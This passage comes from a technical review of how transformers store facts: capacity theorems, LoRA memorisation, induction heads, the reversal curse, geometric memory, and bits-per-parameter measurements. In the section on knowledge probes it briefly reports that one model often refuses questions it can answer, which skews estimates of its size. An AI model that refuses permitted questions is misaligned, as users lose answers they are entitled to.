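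If an MLP holds the facts and the rest of the network only looks them up, replacing the MLP should change the facts and nothing else. Garcia and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer trained on synthetic sentences about books and their authors, with a fact-storing MLP that was kept frozen during training. They then built a new MLP that stored different authors for some of the books, and swapped it in without further training.

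With 10% of the facts changed, the swap scored 0.999 on a measure that combines learning the new facts, keeping the old ones and handling paraphrases. AlphaEdit, the best competing method, adjusts the existing weights and scored 0.550. The swap raised perplexity on other tokens by only 2%.

The transformer had learned from the start to use a separate fact store, so this test was easier than editing an existing language model. An ordinary model has many MLP layers, which may do more than store facts, so one can't simply build a replacement from a list of facts. The result shows that a modular memory of this kind can work, but it does not show whether ordinary training produces one.

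### Adding memories to a pretrained model

All of these theorems start with an empty memory, while a model that learns something new after pretraining already has a great deal of knowledge in its weights. Stepanyants, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs*, worked out what this changes. They studied LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that freezes a pretrained matrix $W_0$ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

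$$W=W_0+UV^\top.$$

The task is to memorise a text word for word, so each position is an association between the preceding context and the next token. Stepanyants and colleagues changed only the second matrix of the last MLP layer. Let $R$ be the rank of the update, $N$ the number of output coordinates it can change, and $M$ the size of the vocabulary.

Without the pretrained weights, and for a vocabulary much larger than $N$, the number of different tokens that the update can store is approximately

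$$\frac{NR}{2\ln(M/N)}.$$

Capacity grows in proportion to the rank and falls only slowly as the vocabulary grows. The formula leaves out corrections that are still large at realistic sizes. With $R=2$, $N=750$ and the 128,256-token vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B, it gives about 150 different tokens, while the full calculation allows nearly 300.

At rank 2, each token in the vocabulary has a position in a disc, each context has a direction, and the token farthest along that direction scores highest. A token inside the disc always scores lower than some token near the edge, so all the tokens of the text must lie on the rim. If $P$ of them are evenly spaced, each outscores its neighbours by only about $2\pi^2/P^2$. This margin is 0.0002 for 300 tokens and approaches zero as the text gets longer.

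In tests with four stories of 600 tokens, restoring the pretrained weights of Llama-3.1-8B raised capacity from about 0.8 stored positions per output coordinate to between 3 and 5, and raised the largest possible margin to about 0.22. The pretrained model already scores the right token above nearly all the others, even when it doesn't rank it first. The update only has to raise that token above a few high-scoring competitors, so the tokens no longer need to cluster at the rim.

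A simplified model makes the effect calculable. In it, the pretrained network prefers one wrong token to the right one by an amount $\Delta$, and prefers the right one to every other token by 1. The largest margin is then

$$\frac{2}{1+\Delta_{\max}},$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest such preference in the text. This doesn't shrink as the text gets longer. More surprising tokens need larger corrections, and across 104 stories, how predictable a story was to the pretrained model explained 60% of the variation in its margin.

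The margin matters because language models usually sample their next token at random instead of always taking the most likely one. Temperature sets how random the sampling is. With the pretrained weights, the chance of reciting a 600-token story without a mistake was 50% at temperatures of 0.02 to 0.04, but without them the temperature had to be about 0.0002 to get the same chance. Even the larger margin is modest, since at a temperature of 0.5 one recited story went wrong after its first word.

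These experiments used a pretrained model but did not train it by ordinary fine-tuning. Stepanyants and colleagues searched for the codes and token positions with the largest margin, then calculated the matrix $V$ that produces those codes from the stored contexts. They did not constrain how the update affected other contexts, and the model produced incoherent text when sampling left the stored story. The figures therefore describe how much one update can hold, not how much a model can learn while keeping its other abilities.

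## Training experiments with made-up facts and tasks

Capacity theorems establish how much a memory could hold, but not what gradient descent stores in it. Researchers can study this by training models on made-up data. Because they know exactly what the model has to store, they can look for it in the weights or test whether the model uses it in ways that one theory allows and another doesn't.

### Removing noise from a prompt

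Hopfield networks are usually tested on whether they return a stored pattern exactly. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) tests attention on a task where exact retrieval is usually the wrong answer. Each prompt contains a list of vectors drawn from one random distribution, followed by another vector from the same distribution with Gaussian noise added. The model must output that last vector without the noise. Each prompt uses a new distribution, so the model has to get information about it from context memory.

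Each prompt listed 500 vectors, all with 16 coordinates. Depending on the task, the vectors lay in a random flat subspace, on a random sphere or in eight tight clusters. The model was a single attention head with two trained matrices, one for comparing the query with the listed vectors and one for transforming the output.

A one-dimensional example shows why a partial average can be the best answer. Suppose the clean value is either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the noise has variance 1, and the model receives 0.5 as input. By Bayes' rule, the clean value is $+1$ with probability 0.73. Answering $+1$ gives an average squared error of 1.08, because the squared error is 4 when the clean value is $-1$. Answering 0.46, the average of the two values weighted by their probabilities, reduces the average squared error to 0.79.

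If the candidates $x_i$ all have the same length, the probability of each one given a noisy query $q$ is proportional to $\exp(x_i\cdot q/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. These probabilities are softmax weights with $\beta=1/\sigma^2$, so attention can compute the best answer directly, and it should spread its weight more evenly when the query is noisier. Smart and colleagues prove that in this case the answer approaches the theoretical optimum as the prompt grows.

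Both matrices started with random weights and ended training close to multiples of the identity. In the subspace task, the trained head essentially reached the lowest achievable squared error of 5.3, compared with 16 for always answering zero. When the matrices are multiples of the identity, the values equal the keys up to scale, and in this special case attention matches Hopfield retrieval. The task favours this case because the output has to lie in the same space as the query.

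If $\alpha$ is the multiple in the output matrix, the trained head takes one gradient descent step of size $\alpha$ on the energy function of Ramsauer and colleagues, with its quadratic term divided by $\alpha$. Taking more steps can make the answer worse. In the example with $+1$ and $-1$, each step replaces $s$ with $\tanh(\beta s)$. At noise variance 1, repeated steps take every query to 0, which loses the information in the query and gives an expected error of 1.00 instead of 0.79. At noise variance 0.25, one step moves a query of 0.3 to 0.83, with an expected error of 0.31. Further steps bring it almost exactly to the stored value $+1$, which overstates the certainty the query supports and raises the error to 0.33.

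Smart and colleagues chose tasks that one layer can solve, and their squared-error loss favors averaging. Averaging would not help a model recall one of two locker codes in a prompt, because the average of the codes opens neither locker. The learned parameters also don't identify the energy function precisely. In the cluster task, the learned $\beta$ was near 5, although the formula for very tight clusters predicts 10, and the difference had little effect on the loss.

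### An induction head made of three memories

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) studied how a transformer learns to use context memory and weight memory together. They generated strings of 256 characters in which most characters followed fixed letter-pair frequencies taken from Shakespeare. But in each string, a few trigger characters each had a fixed successor, chosen anew for that string. The model could store the letter-pair frequencies in its weights, but it had to find the triggers' successors in the prompt.

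A two-layer transformer predicted these successors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every string, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. The two-layer model had formed an induction head, a mechanism that continues "a b … a" with "b". A head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of "b" also records that "a" came before it. When "a" appears again, a head in the second layer finds that position and returns "b".

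To see how this forms, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model and froze its embeddings and several matrices at random values. The induction head then needs three outer-product memories:

| Trained matrix | Association it must store |
|---|---|
| First-layer key matrix | each position with the one before it |
| Second-layer key matrix | each trigger with the mark "preceded by this trigger" |
| Second-layer output matrix | each token that attention retrieves with the prediction of that token |

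They measured recall as the share of these pairs for which the correct partner scored highest. Recall shows whether a trained linear layer contains the particular pairs that the mechanism requires. Writing the layer as a sum of outer products is not enough to show this, because any linear layer can be written that way.

Freezing different matrices for the first 300 training steps revealed the order of learning. The key matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned its associations, while the output matrix could learn them alone. At the start, attention spreads evenly over the string, so the output matrix receives an average of all the tokens. That average always includes the correct successor, while other tokens are no more common than usual, and the output matrix can learn from this difference. Once it has, attending to the right token improves the prediction, so the second-layer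 key matrix can start to learn, followed by the first-layer one. Bietti and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps in this order are enough to learn the associations.

When the researchers trained all parts of the model together, it learned the letter-pair frequencies before the induction head. Later in training, recall fell slightly in the output matrix, and the feed-forward layer drifted away from the pure letter-pair frequencies. The feed-forward layer was probably starting to use the induction head's output, so the proposed division of labour no longer described the model exactly. Such measurements can detect only associations that the researchers specified in advance.

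### What the first-layer memory missed

The first-layer memory in this account needs a separate association for every position, and training strengthens the early ones most. The head only has to work where a trigger first appears, which is usually near the start. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, point out that the association at position $t$ weakens roughly as $1/t$, and is weaker still if triggers rarely first appear there. In their experiments, a model trained on strings of 256 tokens lacked most of the associations beyond position 128.

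Real language models don't lose the ability to copy patterns halfway through a prompt. Wang and Sato attribute the difference to how the model represents position. Relative encoding represents how far back a token is, so the head only needs to associate each token with "one place back", which works at every position. The model with relative encoding stored over 90% of its intended associations. However, these associations depend on the tokens, so the mechanism fails for tokens that never appeared in training, while one based on absolute positions would still work.

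They also derived what happens when the prompt contradicts the weights. If the current token is $q$, the score of a candidate $v$ is approximately

$$\log p(v\mid q)+\tau\,\frac{n(q,v)}{\sum_{v'}n(q,v')},$$

where $p$ is the probability stored during training, $n(q,v)$ counts how often $v$ follows $q$ in the prompt, and $\tau$ is the strength of the induction head. If $q$ precedes one word three times and another once, the prompt favours the first by $\tau/2$. A stored preference of 100 to 1 for the second word is worth 4.6, so the prompt wins only if $\tau$ is above 9.2.

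To test this, Wang and Sato trained a model on pairs of capitals and countries, then gave it 1,000 prompts that paired a capital with two unfamiliar partners. The model chose a partner more often the more often it appeared, and its preference switched when the counts were about equal. The model also returned more answers from its weights at that point, as the formula predicts, because each partner gets only half of $\tau$. It also returned more answers from its weights when one partner filled almost the whole prompt, which the formula does not predict.

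### How long sequences make facts harder to learn

Nichani and colleagues assumed orthogonal embeddings when they proved that gradient descent learns every fact. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) analysed training with random, overlapping embeddings in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*. Their one-layer transformer reads $L$ random tokens, one of them marked, and must output the answer paired with the marked token. Every token in the vocabulary has its own answer, so a vocabulary of $M$ tokens means $M$ facts.

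For a model without an MLP layer, they proved that three gradient steps on $N$ training examples suffice if, apart from logarithmic factors,

$$d^2\gtrsim\max\!\left(M,\;\frac{M^{2/3}L^{8/3}}{N^{4/3}}\right).$$

The first term is the space needed to store the facts, and the second is the extra size needed to learn them from noisy sequences. With 10,000 facts and 10,000 examples, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the first term is larger for sequences of up to about 316 tokens, and a matrix of 10,000 parameters is enough. At 1,000 tokens, the requirement rises to about 215,000 parameters. Training on ten times as many examples brings it back to 10,000.

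Length matters because attention starts evenly spread, so the marked token contributes only $1/L$ of the attention output. This factor applies both when the model starts to learn the answers and when it uses those answers to learn where to attend, so the signal shrinks as $1/L^2$. The noise from the other tokens shrinks more slowly, and it is larger when the embeddings have few dimensions and overlap more.

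In experiments with sequence length proportional to vocabulary size, the number of parameters required grew as $M^{2.02}$, close to the predicted $M^2$. With more training data, the exponent fell to 1.42, compared with a predicted 1.32. Vural and colleagues fitted these exponents at accuracies of 10% to 15%, so the exponents describe the start of learning rather than complete recall.

The requirement is higher partly because training stops after three steps. When Vural and colleagues trained the model for 16 passes through the data with Adam, a standard optimiser, the requirement grew at close to the optimal rate even for long sequences, though longer sequences still needed more parameters at every stage. They also proved that any method relying on noisy versions of the initial attention outputs fails if it has too few examples, and that the number needed depends on both $L$ and $d$. This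 bound is weaker than the requirement above, so it doesn't settle how far a better training method could reduce that requirement.

The mark makes the task easier than ordinary reading, where a model has to work out which word matters. Still, the result shows that the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how many facts a model learns. Vural and colleagues suggest that less noisy sequences would help, and compare this to the common practice of training language models mostly on short texts before extending them to long ones.

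### The reversal curse

A language model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't produce A when given B, a failure called the reversal curse. This failure of memory stored in the model's weights distinguishes two kinds of associative memory whose formulas can look alike.

A Hopfield network would store the fact "A is B" as one pattern, with A in some units and B in the others. The weight between two units is the same in both directions, so either half of the pattern can retrieve the other. If language models stored facts this way, learning "A is B" would also teach them to get from B to A.

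An outer-product memory with separate keys and values behaves differently. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the input vectors for the two names, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ the vectors used to score them as outputs. Learning to answer B when given A adds $u_Be_A^\top$ to the weights. If the model is then given B, it computes

$$u_Be_A^\top e_B=(e_A\cdot e_B)\,u_B,$$

which is a small multiple of B's own output vector. For random vectors of 1,024 dimensions, the score for A is typically about 0.001 in size, compared with 1 for the original question. The matrix does contain the reverse association, since multiplying $u_B$ by its transpose returns $e_A$, but a transformer never performs that multiplication when it answers a question.

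The reversal curse is therefore strong evidence against symmetric storage of facts in the weights. It is weaker evidence for key-value storage, because many other systems trained only to predict the next word would also learn facts in only one direction.

Known remedies change the training data, for example by adding reversed or reordered versions of the text. The problem persists in recent controlled experiments. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on links between the nodes of a large network. Models trained only on parent-to-child links did poorly at tracing a path from a child back to its ancestors. Models trained only on child-to-parent links could do this, at least on smaller networks, but failed to produce the path in the opposite order. Models trained on both kinds of link succeeded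 at both tasks.

### Facts that form a graph

Those experiments mainly tested whether a model stores facts as a lookup table at all. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a path-star graph, in which thousands of separate paths of equal length extend from one central node. The training data included every link in both directions and complete paths for 75% of the end points. In each path example, the model was given an end point and had to produce the path from the centre to it. The test used the remaining end points, whose complete paths the model had never seen.

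The hardest part is the first step away from the centre, because the model must identify which path contains the end point before it takes that step. With 10,000 paths, a random guess is right once in 10,000 attempts. After the first step, the model only has to follow links it has memorised.

A 12-layer transformer trained from scratch solved this task on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes. Its accuracy on unseen paths reached 100% on some graphs and was far above chance on others. It still succeeded when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained it to predict only the first step. But when the graph was in the prompt and changed with every example, models trained in the usual way did no better than chance, even with just two paths.

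To explain why this is surprising, they define two kinds of weight memory. Let $\Phi(u)$ be the embedding of node $u$. In their definition, an associative memory is an outer-product memory $W$ of the linked pairs, with random or orthogonal embeddings. It scores node $v$ as the answer to $u$ by $\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v)$. The score is high only for directly linked nodes, and the embeddings themselves contain no information about the graph. A geometric memory uses

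$$\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v),$$

with embeddings arranged so that the score reflects how close two nodes are in the graph, even if they never appeared together in training.

In the associative memory, an end point six links from the centre has no direct connection to the first node of its path. The model has to work back from the end point, looking up one node at a time, before it produces its first token. Twelve layers are enough for these lookups, but learning them is hard when the only feedback is on the final result. A chain with five correct lookups and one wrong one scores as badly as a random guess, so the gradient doesn't indicate which lookup to fix. If there were 10 possible operations at each of six steps, the model would have to find the right combination among a million, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the path.

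In a geometric memory, all the nodes on a path can have similar embeddings. The model can then find the first step with a single comparison, by choosing the neighbour of the centre whose embedding is most similar to that of the end point. The trained embeddings had this structure, with the first and last nodes of a path closer to each other than to nodes on other paths.

The exponential difficulty has been argued but not proved for this task. Existing proofs mostly show that some function in a large class is hard to learn, not that a particular one is. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they froze the token embeddings at random values to keep them from forming a geometry. The model failed to learn the task in 50,000 passes through the data. They call this preliminary evidence, since freezing the embeddings might hamper learning in some other way.

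### Why a geometry forms

The geometry also appeared, though less distinctly, in transformers trained only on individual links, without path-finding examples. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained such a model to find the first step of a path, its accuracy on unseen paths briefly rose to a high level before collapsing, so the links alone had evidently given it some knowledge of the whole graph.

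Lack of space doesn't explain the geometry either, because the models were large enough to store every link in a lookup table, according to the capacity results of Nichani and colleagues. On small graphs, simple networks with frozen embeddings learned such a table in as few as two training steps, while learning a geometry took 100 or more. The geometry also isn't a more compact description. A path-star graph has one link fewer than it has nodes, so listing the links takes about as much space as giving each node a position.

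The proposed explanation uses the graph's adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The entries of $A^k$ count the routes of $k$ steps between two nodes. If $A$ has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $A^k$ has the eigenvalue $\lambda^k$, so the largest eigenvalues dominate as $k$ grows. For example, eigenvalues of 2 and 1 in $A$ become 64 and 1 in $A^6$. The leading eigenvectors therefore describe the large-scale structure of the graph. A model whose embeddings keep only those eigenvectors will place distant nodes on the same path close together, even though it was trained only on single links.

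Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied how this happens in a much simpler model, which has only embeddings and scores two nodes by their dot product. On a ring of 15 nodes, its embeddings used just two dimensions, though 100 were available. Each training step changes the embedding matrix $V$ by

$$\Delta V=\eta\,C\,V,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $C$ depends on the difference between the true links and the model's current predictions. At first, the relevant eigenvalues of $C$ are negative, so every direction in the embeddings shrinks. As training continues, the eigenvalues for the large-scale directions reach zero first. Those directions stop shrinking and survive, while the others fade away. The account rests on simulations and a partial proof.

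This simple model can't form an ordinary lookup table, so it doesn't explain why a transformer, which can form one, forms a geometry instead. The transformers' embeddings were also less orderly than the simple model's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix the two kinds of memory, but they have no method for separating them in a network with many layers. Mamba, a sequence model that doesn't use attention, also solved the task and formed a geometry, so the effect isn't specific to transformers.

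### How far the associative view survives

These graph results come from symbolic tasks and small or medium-sized models trained from scratch. On a harder graph, where every path branches at each node, models tested on branches that shared nothing with the training branches scored above chance but well below the accuracy reached on the simpler graph. In ordinary language, tests of whether models can combine two memorised facts without writing out the steps have given mixed results. Nobody has shown that a large language model arranges everyday facts in this way.

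Many everyday facts also lack the structure that makes a geometry useful. For example, knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that the associative view is sufficient for such facts, and consider the geometric view necessary only when facts depend on one another.

The training set-up also affects whether the model learns a geometry or a lookup table. On the ring of 15 nodes, changing only the standard deviation of the initial embeddings, from 0.02 to 1, took the model from a weak geometry to a pure lookup table. Larger embeddings probably change direction less during training, so they stay closer to the fixed random keys that the theory assumes. Raising the learning rate or penalising large weights brought a geometry back.

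One could also argue that a geometric memory is still an associative memory, since it retrieves answers by comparing vectors. The general key-value formula does not require the keys to be random. Overlap between keys causes crosstalk in an outer-product memory, but it lets the model find an unseen path in the path-star task.

This reply keeps the formula but drops the assumption that keys are random or well separated, which most of the capacity theorems rely on. If training moves the keys to reflect relations among the facts, a theory of weight memory also has to predict where the keys end up, and the number of facts alone no longer determines how much space they take up.

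## Measurements of how much knowledge models hold per parameter

Researchers who measure trained models usually count bits rather than facts, because the same number of facts can take up different amounts of space. When a program generates the facts at random, information theory gives the minimum number of bits any system needs to store them.

### Counting bits in an invented biography

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of people who don't exist. A program picks each person's attributes uniformly at random, so an attribute with $k$ possible values is worth $\log_2 k$ bits:

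| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Gender | 2 | 1.00 |

That makes about 47.6 bits per person. The biographies also mention the city where each person works, but the employer determines the city, so it adds no information. The model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur in the data. With a million people, this adds $\log_2 160$, or 7.3 bits, per person. The whole dataset then holds about 55 million bits, and a model that learned all of it with 27.5 million parameters would store 2 bits per parameter.

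Most models learn only part of the data, so the measure gives partial credit. For $N$ people and $P$ parameters, the ratio is

$$R=\frac{N}{P}\left[\log_2\frac{N_0}{e^{\ell_{\text{name}}}}+\log_2\frac{S_0}{e^{\ell_{\text{value}}}}\right],$$

where $N_0$ is the number of possible names, $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and the two $\ell$ terms are the model's average losses on names and attributes. A model that has narrowed a university down to three equally likely candidates gets $\log_2(300/3)$, or 6.6 of the 8.2 bits. Ordinary wording such as "was born on" counts for nothing.

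### Two bits after a thousand exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models of 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models of every size stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. When each fact had appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter, so a fact that is rare in the training text takes about twice as many parameters to store.

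Mixing seven junk tokens into the training data for every useful one cut the amount of useful knowledge models stored by a factor of about 20 after 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 after 1,000. Starting each useful passage with a special token reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2, evidently because the model learned from the token which passages were worth storing.

Removing every MLP layer left the knowledge stored near 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but lowered it by a factor of more than 1.5 after 100. These results agree with the proof by Nichani and colleagues that either attention or MLP layers can hold facts, and suggest that MLP layers mainly help a model learn them quickly. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits barely reduced the knowledge stored, while rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

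The number of bits stored per parameter doesn't show which cue retrieves a fact. Models trained on a single fixed wording of each biography stored slightly less than 2 bits per parameter, but earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained this way could answer almost no questions about the people, even after fine-tuning. In associative-memory terms, the key for each fact was probably the preceding text rather than the person's name.

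### Random strings and a reference model

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on random tokens instead of text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence 704. As the dataset grew, the number of bits a model had memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to 35,700 complete sequences, or 3.65 bits per parameter. The average over 16 model shapes was 3.5 bits per parameter, and a line fitted across them gave the commonly quoted 3.6. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only to 3.8.

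Real text is harder to score, because a model can predict much of it without having seen it. A model that completes "What is $2^{100}$?" correctly may have memorised the answer or may have calculated it. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. The memorised content of a text $x$ is

$$M(x)=\max\!\left(0,\;\log_2\frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right),$$

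which is the number of bits the trained model saves when it compresses $x$, beyond what the reference saves. If the reference needs 200 bits for a passage and the model needs 150, the model has memorised 50 bits. If the model needs 220, it has memorised none. For random strings, the reference is a uniform guess, so every bit saved counts as memorisation.

On web text, models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. Beyond that point, memorisation fell and performance on unseen text improved. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to share information between passages, which forces it to find general patterns.

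This separation doesn't measure how many facts a model stores. The reference for text is a model trained on far more data, which already encodes the fact that Paris is the capital of France. When a smaller model learns this fact, the method doesn't count it as memorised. The capacity estimate comes only from the random strings.

### Why the constants differ

Much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes from the difference in tasks. Every token of a random string counts towards the measured number of bits. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences, recognise names made of several tokens, and return the same fact after many different wordings, and the measurement doesn't count any of this.

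Training time also differs. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so a dataset just large enough to fill the 6.86-million-parameter model would have been repeated about 57,000 times. In their two largest datasets, sequences were repeated far less often. With 4 million sequences, each appeared about 500 times and the models stored roughly a fifth less. With 8 million, each appeared about 250 times and the models stored nearly half less.

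The number of bits a transformer stores per parameter is not fixed, and it can be much lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small transformers that had to memorise random labels. Storage again grew linearly with the number of parameters, but at 0.78 bits per parameter.

### A width that grows with the logarithm

A study from October 2026 seems to contradict the straight line. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise $N$ random facts without an error. Each fact linked a subject and one of three relations to an object, and every entity had its own token. The researchers tuned the training settings for each dataset and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. For 45 to 49,920 facts, the smallest sufficient width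 was close to

$$d=2.76\ln(N+81)-10.1.$$

A statistical test rejected a power law, but this result depends on the largest datasets. With at most 6,240 facts, the test could not distinguish the two forms.

If width grows with $\ln N$, the attention and MLP matrices grow only with its square. At 49,920 facts they had 4,617 parameters, while the facts contained about 700,000 bits. That would be 152 bits for each parameter, more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must have been somewhere else. It was in the embedding table, which has one vector per entity and therefore grows with the dataset:

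| Facts | Smallest width | Embeddings' share of parameters | Bits per parameter, all counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 6.7 | 56% | 1.71 |
| 1,560 | 10.3 | 79% | 2.06 |
| 12,480 | 16.0 | 95% | 2.15 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 2.18 |

The two results are therefore compatible. The table has about $N/3$ rows of length $d$, so its size grows roughly as $N\ln N$, as does the number of bits in the data. If the fitted formula held for larger and larger datasets, the ratio would gradually fall to about 1.6 bits per parameter. The exponential capacity of modern Hopfield networks likewise excludes the storage for the patterns.

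In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe how embeddings can hold the facts, and prove that a width of order $R\ln N$ is enough for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. Each subject's embedding is a sum of vectors for all its attributes, and a small MLP uses the relation to select one of them. The embedding for "France" therefore contains "Paris", and the MLP stores no facts about particular countries.

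Basareh and colleagues also made the table smaller by replacing 9,216 entities and one relation with 96 entities and 96 relations, which kept the number of facts at 9,216. The required width rose from 6 to 45, and most of the parameters were now in the attention and MLP matrices. Although storage had shifted to these matrices, the ratio changed little, from 2.2 bits per parameter to 1.8, counting every parameter.

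Adding layers gives a similar result. At a width of 8, the largest dataset a model could memorise grew about 6.6 times, from 730 facts with one layer to 4,850 with sixteen. The total number of parameters also grew less than sixteenfold, and at every depth the models stored between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter.

Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may have much greater knowledge capacity than earlier work implied. Their GPT-2 results don't support this when the parameter count includes the embeddings. A large language model also has a fixed vocabulary and spells most names with several tokens, so it can't add an embedding row for every new entity. Capacity per parameter does depend on the architecture, though. A version of the newer OLMo-3 design memorised 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while GPT-2 needed a width of 14. The OLMo-3 version stored about 2.7 bits per parameter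 if it has separate input and output embedding tables, and twice that if it shares one.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer passes its input through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, tested whether looping also lets a model store more knowledge. They trained models of 1 million to 40 million parameters on invented biographies, showing them each fact 1,000 times. Models that ran their layers four times and models that ran them once both stored about 2 bits per parameter.

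Looping did help models combine what they had stored. On nested arithmetic with up to 24 operations, a three-layer model scored 11% when its layers ran once and 92% when they ran four times. An ordinary 12-layer model, which does the same amount of computation as the four-loop model, scored 35%. The result fits the theory of Hopfield networks, in which repeated retrieval steps can change which memory is retrieved but don't add new memories, though it would also fit almost any other theory of storage.

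### Obscure facts and the size of closed models

Companies often don't disclose how many parameters their models have. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tries to estimate the number from what a model knows. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, down to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. A model can't work out facts like these by reasoning, so it has to have stored them to answer the questions.

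Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. For models that divide their layers into experts, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar pattern in their experiments, where a model with 32 experts used under 9% of its parameters at a time but stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary model of the same total size.

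The estimates for closed models are rough. The study puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. A tenfold increase in size raises the score by only 16 points, so a model that declines to answer 5% more of the questions it knows appears half as large. Claude Opus 4.8, which often refuses, is estimated at 236 billion, well below the estimates for its predecessors, and Li treats such figures as lower bounds. The critique *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* showed that an earlier version of the study gave single numbers that depended heavily on how it penalised wrong answers. Li agreed in an online reply that "no single point estimate is honest".

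The straight line in this test is also weak evidence about storage. Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six models could answer them, and each of the five models with a known size was 4 to 15 times larger than the one before. A test built this way tends to give equal gains for equal multiples of size.

A model's failure on obscure questions doesn't show that its memory is full. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could hold at 2 bits per parameter. Models a hundred times larger still miss most of the questions in the hardest tiers, probably because they saw the relevant facts too rarely to learn them.

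Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, include frequency directly. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed and were relevant. For 16 models from four families, the quality of the answers followed

$$\text{quality}=\sigma(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic. For a topic with a million works, the formula predicts 0.25 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.81 for a 405-billion one. With a thousand works, the larger model drops to 0.51. A topic with a tenth as many works needs a model about twice as large for the same quality. The formula explains 60% of the variation.

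Smith and colleagues motivate this form with an account of crosstalk in which frequent facts have a stronger signal and larger models have less interference. They also say that the data are consistent with this form but do not rule out others. The number of works on a topic is also an ambiguous measure, because a topic with a million papers has far more correct answers to a request for ten.

### What proportional storage rules out

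The theoretical limit for a single linear matrix was 0.72 bits per parameter. The measured figures are almost three times that for the biographies and five times for the random strings. They don't contradict the theorem, because it assumes fixed random keys and values, whereas a transformer trains its embeddings and has several nonlinear layers. The measured figures would be even higher if they left embeddings out of the parameter count, as the theorem does.

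The measurements also use different criteria. Basareh and colleagues, like the theorem, require every right answer to score highest, while the other two measurements add up probabilities and give credit for partial knowledge. Even among simple networks, the constant depends on the task, since a perceptron that learns random yes-or-no answers can store 2 bits per parameter. This value probably matches the figure from the biographies by coincidence.

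The linear relationship between capacity and parameter count is by itself weak evidence for associative memory. A parameter stored with 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information, so any storage method that uses a constant fraction of this space will have capacity proportional to its size. This includes compressed files, which are not considered associative memories.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that the knowledge a model stores grows in proportion to its number of parameters, which rules out the possibility that each hidden unit of an MLP layer holds one fact. A layer with vectors of 1,024 numbers has 4,096 hidden units and about 8.4 million parameters. With one 10-bit fact per hidden unit, it would store 0.005 bits per parameter, and this ratio would halve each time the width doubled. Facts must therefore share parameters. They do so in an outer-product memory, but also in other distributed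 codes, so the finding does not show which kind of code the models use.

### Errors as a sharper test

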